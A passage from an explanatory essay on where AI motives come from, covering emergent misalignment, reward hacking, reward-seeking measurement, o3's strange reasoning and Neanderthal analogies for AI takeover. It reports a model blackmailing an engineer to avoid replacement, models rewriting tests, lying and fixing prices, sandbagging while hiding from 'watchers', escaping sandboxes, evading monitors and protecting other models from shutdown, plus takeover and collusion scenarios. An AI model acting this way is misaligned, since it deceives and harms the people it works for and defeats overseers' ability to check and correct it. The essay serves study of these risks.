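Two of their other experiments are harder to explain if the model has simply taken on the character of a villain. When they changed only the format of the harmful examples, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A character who gives dangerous medical advice should be about as bad in either format. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%,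 though it should have fallen if both models had learned the same villain.

Their comparison with deliberate role-play is less convincing. When they instructed four models to act evil, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), whereas the two were correlated after harmful fine-tuning. But the correlation was −0.66 in Ai2's Olmo, almost the same as after harmful fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another model.

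Both explanations can be partly true. Distance helps to predict which prompts will get a harmful answer, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on faulty code recommends enslaving humans instead of just making mistakes. Explaining that seems to require a link between bad code and bad intentions, and human writing is the obvious source of one. There may also be several villain characters. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This would explain why removing one villain doesn't fix a model that has learned another. But an explanation that allows enough villains could fit almost any result.

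Another possibility, argued for in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning wears away the safety training that companies add at the end of training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got much the same result from a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training.

Costa and Vicente think that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality in the role of 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers on the scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't become less capable overall. If this is right, fine-tuning makes every character cruder and less consistent, in addition to replacing a helpful character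 with a nasty one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

### Measuring what models prefer

Characters in stories have preferences, and researchers have tried to measure the preferences of AI assistants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results.

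Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better the formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

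Larger models fitted better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have real value systems and aren't just repeating biases from their training data. They also report some disturbing values, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

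Coherence is weaker evidence of values than it seems. A model would never produce a cycle if it ranked the 500 events by how pleasant their descriptions sounded, or by how popular it had learned they were. Forced answers can also reflect habits of wording. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 working out that 3 + 5 is 8, telling the user "No", and then correcting itself, apparently because it habitually answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

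Mazeika and colleagues correct for a model's habit of favoring one answer label by presenting each pair of options in both orders. A model that always answers "A" then gives each outcome half of its votes. This removes the bias from the ranking, but it also makes a model whose answers depend entirely on layout look like one with no preference.

When Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of a question, the harmfulness of language models' answers varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. The models had already had harmful training, so ordinary assistants may be steadier. But a value that depends on such fragments isn't much of a guide to what a model will do.

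Marks and colleagues describe a way to test for a preference without asking for one. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the Assistant's next task. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

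So post-training created a tendency to favour the Assistant's preferred task, even when the Assistant isn't speaking. This might be only an aversion to harmful text, since the same model also changes the subject when someone gives it the start of a recipe for anthrax.

### What may lie outside the character

The coin test is hard to explain if a model is a neutral simulator and all its goals belong to its characters. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. Alternatively, the network itself may have acquired preferences. In the extreme version of this second possibility, which AI researchers call the shoggoth, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that only plays the Assistant. Trained models mostly show no coherent goals when they write outside a conversation. Marks and colleagues count this against a strong shoggoth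 view, but they don't think the evidence settles the matter.

They also describe a case in between. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies. Or it could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The system would then deceive the user even though neither character lies. Someone who understood both characters perfectly would still miss the deception, because it comes from the switch between them.

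The persona account may also look better than it is, because interpretability researchers may find features that come from human text easier to recognise. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a system can reach human-like judgments through quite non-human internal processes. Networks have also learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to weaken one of their reasons for trusting the persona account, although in 2025 they saw no sign that the account was predicting behaviour less well.

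### Human-like does not mean friendly

Even if the persona account is completely right, it implies only that an assistant's motives will be recognisable. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from traits people know well in one another, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

Claude Opus 4's blackmail is the best-known example. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. The plan would be familiar to thriller readers, which fits Anthropic's view that the model learned it from stories.

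The testers designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious move, so we can infer little from it about how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The result still matters even if the model was only acting out a story, because an assistant with access to real email that acted out the same story would send the engineer a real threat.

Greed, like fear, is a familiar human motive. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, though nobody had threatened it. Plenty of human managers have fixed prices and lied too.

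Resentment may be harder to prevent. Most characters made to do dull work without their consent come to resent it, so a model may portray the Assistant as resentful too, and perhaps as willing to sabotage its developer. Marks and colleagues stress that this could happen whether or not the model has experiences. Training the Assistant to say that it has no feelings might make things worse, because the model could infer that the Assistant is hiding them. Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if its interests mattered, partly as a safety measure.

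Even kind human motives, such as care for relatives, need a suitable target. An assistant that learned loyalty from human writing could be loyal to its users, its developer or other AI systems.

Human-like motives are easier to detect because people know what to look for. When Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into a training set, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the usual tests still found no misalignment. In their experiments, only about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse nearly all of the damage. Neither method would help much against a motive that no human character has, because researchers wouldn't have a feature to watch.

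Developers can also try to give models better characters to learn from. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, and they see Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to describe a new kind of character. Some of the traits they want are rare in human writing, such as comfort with being switched off or altered, or with working alongside many copies of oneself. In these respects, a safe assistant would have to be less human-like than the characters it learned from.

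## Motives formed by reinforcement learning

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model may get results in ways that nobody has described. Developers now train models on very large numbers of tasks, such as coding problems, that a program can score. Researchers call a task together with its scoring program an environment.

### One task, two strategies

Suppose an environment asks a model to repair a faulty program and gives it a point if the program passes a set of tests. The model can repair the program, which earns the point 40% of the time, or rewrite the tests so that anything passes, which earns it 95% of the time. At first it rewrites the tests in only 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 990 are repairs, of which 396 succeed, and 10 are rewrites, of which 9 or 10 succeed. If the developers then train the model on the successful attempts, about 2.3%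 of what it learns from is cheating. After $n$ rounds, the share of rewrites $p_n$ is given by

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^n.$$

It reaches 64% after six rounds and 98% after ten. Real algorithms are less regular, but they push in the same direction. The effect is worse when a task is broken and no honest repair can pass the tests, because then only the rewrites earn points.

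*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, lists similar cases, including coding models that subtly change the tests and chatbots that invent plausible but wrong answers. It attributes them to the difficulty of writing a reward that captures what the designers want. The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

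The score also doesn't show which parts of an attempt helped. Training makes everything the model did in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including things that didn't help (1a3orn, 2025, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*). 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had begun writing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It also added too many caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores to answers with caveats. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the company went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training. Human authors also add too many caveats, but usually because they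 worry about being wrong. The reward was enough to produce the habit in the model without that worry.

### The task, the score and the habit

A model that scores well in training might have the goal of completing the task or the goal of getting a high score. It might also have no relevant goal, only a habit that training happened to reward. All three can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

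| What drives the model | When the grader and the user want different things | When nobody is grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting the task done | Sides with the user | Does the task properly |
| Wanting the score | Sides with the grader | Hard to predict |
| Habit | Repeats the habit | Repeats the habit |

In one video game, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned a habit of running right instead of looking for the coin. A language model could similarly learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever considering who is scoring it.

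Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to detect score-seeking, which they call reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented news stories, textbooks and papers. Copy A's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. Copy B's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then measured

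$$\text{grader gap}=P_A(\text{comprehension})-P_B(\text{comprehension}).$$

If copy A writes comprehensions 80% of the time and copy B 30%, the gap is 50 points. The gap would be 100 for a model that always obeyed the grader, 0 for one that acted purely from habit, and −100 for one that always obeyed the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, while their preferences between other authorities stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late copy kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early copy was much less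 sensitive to this.

The method also seems to measure roughly what it is meant to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the gap changed far less for a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, and Redwood's researchers thought this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

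*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test in which the prompt asks for one kind of number and a stray field hints that another kind earns a reward. By the end of its reinforcement learning, o3 often followed the hint, sometimes even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and unwanted. It didn't follow the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", so a blind habit of copying whatever the prompt mentions doesn't easily explain its behavior. When warned that humans would review its reasoning, the model often concluded that this was a bluff.

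So something in late o3 does track the score. It is less clear whether the score is a final goal, and this affects the risk. A model that only wants a high score on the current task, like the coffee robot with five minutes to deliver, would gain nothing from a slow takeover. A model that seeks high scores to avoid retraining has a reason to behave well until it can safely misbehave. In the discussion of the toy environment, one of its researchers writes of o3's motive that "we can't tell what it is", but doubts that o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it couldn't handle long tasks.

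### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether learning to cheat on tasks makes a model worse in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple, openly available environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Models that learned to hack rewards became more misaligned on tests of other behaviour. Training in environments that were harder to cheat reduced the effect.

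So did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. One prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help the developers understand their environments. Another has the opposite message, that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks. On the persona account, permission works for the same reason that insecure code written for a class didn't make models hostile. But in *Shallow Beliefs*, training the model on invented documents, meant to inoculate it in the same way, failed to prevent the damage, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief.

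Anthropic later ran a larger test on its own training environments. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them. It then trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or looked possible. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), in simulations this model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems, alter its own reward function and evade monitoring. The same model had done nothing comparable before this training, so the environments very probably caused the behavior.

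Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) discusses what appears to be the same model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, and reports that, surprisingly, it was no worse than the ordinary model when the task involved no hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when urged to. But it would do such things if Anthropic added a prompt saying that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings.

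Hacker Opus therefore looks less like the malicious model that training on insecure code produced and more like a model that behaves differently when a task appears to be scored. This is somewhat reassuring for people who chat with it, but much less so for companies that want AI agents to do long technical jobs, since those jobs closely resemble the graded tasks.

OpenAI's experience with o3 suggests the same. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that they found no sign of a misaligned persona in o3 when it misbehaved, and found no misbehaviour on the parts of Anthropic's 2025 tests that they ran. But o3 had rarely succeeded in hacking its rewards during training, so it may have had little chance to learn the wider misconduct.

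### "Watchers", "vantage" and "marinade"

Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published samples of o3's reasoning, parts of which barely resemble English. 1a3orn quotes a passage containing the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Readers nicknamed the style Thinkish. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* translates some of the vocabulary, such as "watchers" for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. Carlsmith thinks that AI misbehaviour so far has mostly had recognisable motives. The samples gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind", but he thinks it is still unclear how to interpret them.

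1a3orn lists six possible explanations for the odd words in a model's reasoning. The model may have found a more efficient language, or its language may simply have drifted. The words may have happened to accompany success in training. They may help the model get out of a rut, or result from two learned routines interfering with each other. Or the model may be hiding its thoughts. Deleting the words should badly hurt the model's answers if it uses them to think, but should hardly matter if they only happened to accompany success.

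There is some evidence against the idea that o3 used strange words to hide its reasoning. On science puzzles, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as the word appears in ordinary human writing. On alignment tests, where it would have more reason to expect a human reader, it used the word 6,943 times as often as in human writing. If it were hiding its reasoning, it should have used such words more on the alignment tests.

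*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* argues that much of what looks like a new language is human shorthand. Its evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose developers penalised long reasoning. The model shortens "Dog" to "Dg", but it reads text in fragments called tokens, and "Dg" takes two tokens where "Dog" takes one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while the same passage in full words took 89. This is what we would expect if the model were copying people's hurried notes rather than inventing an efficient language. Its occasional Chinese phrases also include an error people make when typing phonetically, where they choose the wrong one of two characters that sound the same.

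This is good evidence about DeepSeek's model, but the stranger samples come from o3. A commenter under the essay, writing as one of the researchers behind the September 2025 samples, argues that reinforcement learning changes what words mean unless developers prevent it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured this in o3. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training. Later they became more common and more often referred to something outside the story the model had been given, such as whoever might be checking its work. The commenter adds that the long, repetitive loops came mostly from later safety training, so they are poor evidence about what reinforcement on tasks does alone.

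Another commenter replies that o3 is the exception. Models from many other companies, some of them more capable and probably trained with more reinforcement learning, write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. The first commenter suspects that those companies trained the reasoning to be readable, in which case it wouldn't show what happens by default. This is possible, but outsiders mostly can't check it, and a theory that attributes every model's readable reasoning to hidden training is hard to refute.

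Both sides could be right about the language, but that would not settle what a model's motives are. When o3 was reasoning about deliberately doing badly on a task, it wrote that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" is an odd word, but wanting to look innocent is a very human motive. A model could also write perfect English and want something no person has wanted. As the vocabulary drifts, people may misread the reasoning, which is currently one of their better sources of evidence about motives.

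### Pupils and examiners

Some motives from reinforcement learning have obvious human parallels. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face acted mainly because they wanted to understand how the program scoring their evaluation worked. Pupils who study only for the exam also want to know how the examiner marks.

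The parallel even fits Hacker Opus fairly well. A pupil who cheats in exams may still be an honest friend, and Hacker Opus cheated when it saw a grader but otherwise refused to do harm. But pupils eventually leave school, whereas a company's agents may spend all day on tasks that look like the ones they trained on. An agent like Hacker Opus could then keep cheating.

The parallel is weaker for the motives behind cheating. Xataka points out that a pupil with a crib sheet intends to deceive, while a model can cheat without that intention, because training only has to favour the behaviour that scores. Punishing the model may therefore teach it something other than honesty. A pupil also had reasons for wanting good marks before the exam, such as getting a job or pleasing her parents, and there are people she would be ashamed to let down. These limit what she will do for a mark. A model may have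 picked up similar scruples from human writing, but the training that rewards its cheating also changes the parameters that store them.

Models may be less reliable than pupils at recognising when they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably and sometimes misjudged what a test rewarded. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked could behave badly whenever it wrongly concludes that it won't be.

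A score-seeker that wanted only a high score on its current task would have modest needs. It wouldn't want territory, as the Neanderthals' neighbours did. But it would have a reason to interfere with the grader, and with people who could correct the grader, if it could do so before the task ended. Longer tasks would give it more time to do this.

### The effect of more reinforcement learning

The best evidence on whether more reinforcement learning makes models less human-like comes from comparing copies of one model saved at different points in training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. Metagaming increased during o3's reinforcement learning, even on one test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that its alignment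 was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage of training included no alignment tests. Newer OpenAI models have also metagamed more as their training went on.

Safety training afterwards had mixed results. The table shows how often o3 metagamed in three tests.

| Test | After reinforcement learning on tasks | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An impossible coding job | 62.1% | 58.3% |
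| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A reason to do badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%, but it rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the test that gave the model a reason to do badly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing the metagaming down.

Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They expect score-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

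The evidence on language is less consistent. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* cite OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, in which 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. But these words often made sense in context, and other companies' models perform well with readable reasoning. Comparisons between different models also can't isolate the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning, because developers change the data and safety training too.

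During o3's training, more reinforcement learning made the model pay more attention to whoever was scoring it. Whether that made it less human-like depends on why it paid attention, and the researchers who have read the most of its reasoning say they can't tell.

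## Neanderthals alive today: a thought experiment about coexistence

Researchers may not be able to tell what an AI wants, so it would help to know whether people could live safely beside stronger beings with different values. Matthew Barnett suggested using Neanderthals to think about this in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

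### The living Neanderthals

Barnett expects AIs to become able to defeat all of humanity. Unlike most people on the forum, he doubts that they would do it. In December 2023 he asked the forum for the best article arguing that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Another user, titotal, added that people who predict extinction rarely explain how it would happen. A third, Nick K., asked whether an AI couldn't take over the world if it was as persuasive as Mao or Franklin Roosevelt and could hold a million times as many conversations.

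Barnett replied with a thought experiment in which people bring back the Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and give them a place in our society. Their numbers grow until they could defeat everyone else if they united. Barnett would still doubt that they had a substantial chance of driving humanity extinct, at least in the near to medium term. He thinks they probably wouldn't want to kill us, even if their values were quite different from ours on average. In his view, anyone who predicted extinction would need to give a specific, plausible account of why it would happen, and the same applies to people who predict extinction from AI.

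This thought experiment doesn't require reviving a Neanderthal, which the anthropologist Jennifer Raff calls "one of the most unethical things I can possibly think of", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrecting Neanderthals* (2025).

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that Nick K. had asked about a takeover, not extinction. Greenblatt thinks extinction is unlikely even if AIs take over. A Neanderthal takeover wouldn't seem very bad to him, particularly if the Neanderthals had picked up the idea of being careful with the universe's resources.

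In Barnett's example, the newcomers have the power of an advanced AI and the motives of our evolutionary relatives. Neanderthals had families, kept some disabled people alive, and had children with modern humans. Revived Neanderthals would also need someone to raise them. These are reasons to trust them that may not apply to AI, so someone who expects AI drives to be alien can agree with Barnett about Neanderthals and still fear AI.

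Greenblatt made roughly this distinction. He estimated that a future run by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one run by humans, but a future run by AIs that had seized power would have only 10–30%. AIs that seize power usually do so against their makers' intentions, so he expected them to be worse than AIs in general. Barnett found this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from human writing and aliens don't. But his own rough figure for unaligned AIs built tomorrow was 15% of the value of aligned ones, so they disagreed more about aliens than about AI.

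### Reasons to expect peace

Barnett didn't list his reasons in that thread, but he gave some in July 2024, in the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Those reasons concern practical incentives, not goodwill.

AIs that went to war to take over would give everyone whose goals they hindered, including other AIs, a reason to resist. Their plot might also be discovered early or fail, and people could then shut them down. An AI can get much of what it wants lawfully instead. One that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Barnett also doesn't expect all AIs to be on one side, and thinks a future war would more likely be between two coalitions that each contained humans and AIs.

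A commenter on an essay by Carlsmith develops this last reason with a comparison to smart people. They could perhaps defeat everybody else, but they don't think of themselves as a side and have no common cause. The commenter adds that every plotter who tells another AI about the plan risks exposure. Suppose each AI in a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. A plot among 20 AIs stays secret with probability

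$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%,$$

and a plot among 100 stays secret less than 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each AI decides independently. That is reasonable for people but doubtful for copies of one model, which have the same parameters and would tend to make the same choice. A plot among 100 copies might therefore be nearly as safe for the plotters as a plot with a single member. Different models may also help each other. The University of California researchers found that AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Another commenter replied that the smart-people argument assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result could look much the same to humans even if the AIs never formed a single coalition.

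### Whether the same reasons failed the real Neanderthals

Erich Grunewald replied that Barnett's reasons had all applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Modern humans ran risks by fighting, could have traded peacefully, and were never one united group. The Neanderthals went extinct anyway, and Grunewald attributes this largely to modern humans. He expects AIs to compete with people for land and energy if alignment is very hard, and to multiply faster than people do. He calls the analogy imperfect and inconclusive.

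The conclusion we can draw from Grunewald's reply depends on why the Neanderthals disappeared, which researchers haven't settled. Even the butchery of Neanderthals at Goyet was probably done by other Neanderthals.

| Main cause of the disappearance | What it would mean for Barnett's reasons |
| --- | --- |
| Killing by modern humans | The costs and risks of fighting didn't prevent it |
| Competition for game and land | The costs of fighting didn't matter, because nobody had to fight |
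| Absorption through interbreeding | Neanderthals could vanish as a people without a war |
| Climate or bad luck | Very little |

So Grunewald's reply doesn't depend on violence. Barnett's first two reasons are about the losses and risks of fighting, and neither would restrain a population that can displace its neighbours just by hunting well. But the Neanderthal case doesn't test the lawful alternative, because hunter-gatherers of that time had no courts or police, and nobody has shown that the two populations traded.

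In his reply, Barnett accepts that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He rejects the stronger claim that a more intelligent population will by default develop instrumental goals that lead to the other's extinction unless it shares the other's values. He is right that one case can't establish a default. The Levant may also be a counterexample, since modern humans seem to have given way to Neanderthals there before Neanderthals gave way to them.

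Neanderthals may not even be an example of the weaker claim, because Barnett considers the evidence that they were less intelligent "rather weak". According to IFLScience, researchers compared 13 brain regions and found that in nine of them, present-day people from the US and China differ more from each other than Neanderthals did from prehistoric modern humans. Brain anatomy is only a rough guide to thinking, but the result makes a large mental difference less likely.

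An essay on Econlib, an economics website, describes the view of Ludovic Slimak, who excavated Grotte Mandrin, that Neanderthals were individualistic craftsmen while modern humans worked collectively and made standardised tools. The essay suggests that modern humans' decisive advantage may have been greater sociability, which let them cooperate in larger groups. If so, whether AIs would act together may matter as much as how intelligent they are. Many AIs could be copies of one model, which challenges this part of Barnett's argument more than any other.

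### Hanson's human-shaped AIs

Hanson, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also expects peace, partly because he thinks AIs will be fairly human. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that developers will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit smoothly into roles people have shaped for one another. He grants that AIs may behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can get away with it, but people do this too, which is why we test and monitor each other.

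Hanson puts more weight on law. Working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their property. He says economists mostly credit the threat of punishment and social disapproval for stopping them, though many people would credit kindness and morality. The killers would also have to fear becoming the targets of a second revolution. He expects similar incentives to restrain AIs.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are not like invading aliens, because they are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, people are giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, music, law and laughter, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they help to build. He compares fear of AI to refusing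 to let anybody leave Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those at home.

By this definition, if the modern humans of Üçağızlı II learned their toolmaking from Neanderthals, they were partly the Neanderthals' descendants. This fairly describes the tools, but it would hardly have comforted a Neanderthal who had lost a hunting ground. Hanson also concedes that once Earth people and space people exist side by side, it might make sense to support one's own side. People and AIs already exist side by side. His argument may be a good reason not to begrudge AIs the distant future, but it doesn't show that people alive now would be safe.

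In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with human-like values. An embezzler can fit into an office without sharing his colleagues' values. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson takes for granted that legal incentives would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Adults who might rob retirees know that other people control the police and the army. If AIs controlled both, only other AIs could threaten them with punishment.

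In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson predicts that early AIs will share many of our values, and that their values will drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy. Once AIs dominate the economy, he expects their values to keep drifting, with less human influence. He doesn't consider this a special reason to fear AI, because he expects human values to change greatly anyway, and for reasons that have little to do with rational argument.

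Carlsmith takes this seriously but concludes instead that if our descendants would come to want things we would find worthless even after careful reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence it more. He is also uncomfortable with that kind of control, and thinks Hanson is right to point out its danger.

In Barnett's thread, Greenblatt quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the same intuition. People who welcome AI descendants picture them as children, but Christiano thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and the future might belong to an automated PepsiCo maximising some equivalent of profit. He considers neither comparison remotely accurate. A corporation inherits a great deal of human culture, including language, law and accounting, so we can infer little about an heir's goals from inheritance in Hanson's sense.

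### Whether caring a little is enough

If AIs took over and the law no longer restrained them, humans might still survive because sparing us could take very few resources. Greenblatt suggests that one part in $10^{12}$ of future resources would be plenty to let everyone live as long as they want and to keep some of human civilisation going, though he is open to giving people a millionth or a thousandth. He was describing a future he would like, not the choices of a hostile AI, but the small share needed matters in both cases.

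Let $w$ be how much an AI values human survival, as a fraction of the value it could get from all its resources. Let $c$ be the share of those resources that sparing humans would cost, and $r$ the chance that the survivors would ruin its plans completely, for example by building a rival AI. The AI spares them if

$$w>c+r.$$

The table shows how much an AI would have to care in several situations. The second row uses the fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts, $R^2/4d^2$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ is its distance from the Sun.

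| Situation | $c$ | $r$ | Care needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's cost, harmless humans | 1 in a trillion | 0 | 1 in a trillion |
| AI uses the rest of the Sun's light and leaves the Earth its share | 1 in 2.2 billion | 0 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| AI uses only the Earth, and humans need a tenth of it | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Greenblatt's cost, humans might ruin the AI's plans | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

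An AI that gave human survival a millionth of its concern would spare people in the first two cases but not in the other two.

An AI that could use resources far from the Earth could leave its neighbours alone much more easily than modern humans could have spared the Neanderthals. In the competition model for the Meuse Basin, with an overlap of 0.9 and food for 1,000 modern humans, 400 Neanderthals would have used up the food of 360 modern humans, or 36% of the total.

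But the AI would probably have to start on Earth, where sparing people would hinder it most. A patient AI might accept a few years' delay because that is short compared with its future, but an impatient one might not. The risk that people would interfere would last longer. The AI could reduce that risk without killing anyone by disarming or confining people, so the survivors might have little freedom.

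The result also depends on how the AI values humans. In the inequality, human survival is a single thing that the AI either secures or loses. If the AI instead valued each unit of resources in human hands at 99% of a unit in its own, it would keep everything, much as the land-use AI with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 cleared every tree. If it only wanted the human species to exist, 10,000 people might satisfy it as well as eight billion, and it would then have no reason to spare the rest.

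Soares, unlike Greenblatt, expects human extinction. An AI could spare humans using few of its resources, which is a good reply to the idea that it would need to love us to let us live. But this doesn't answer Soares and Yudkowsky's doubt that training will produce the right kind of care at all.

### Shared culture and trade

Interbreeding produced people with relatives in both groups. If a Neanderthal woman's grandchild was growing up in a modern human band, she had a reason to care about that band that didn't depend on law or profit. Humans and AIs can't have children together, so any link between them would have to work differently. It would also have to work better, since Neanderthals disappeared despite interbreeding.

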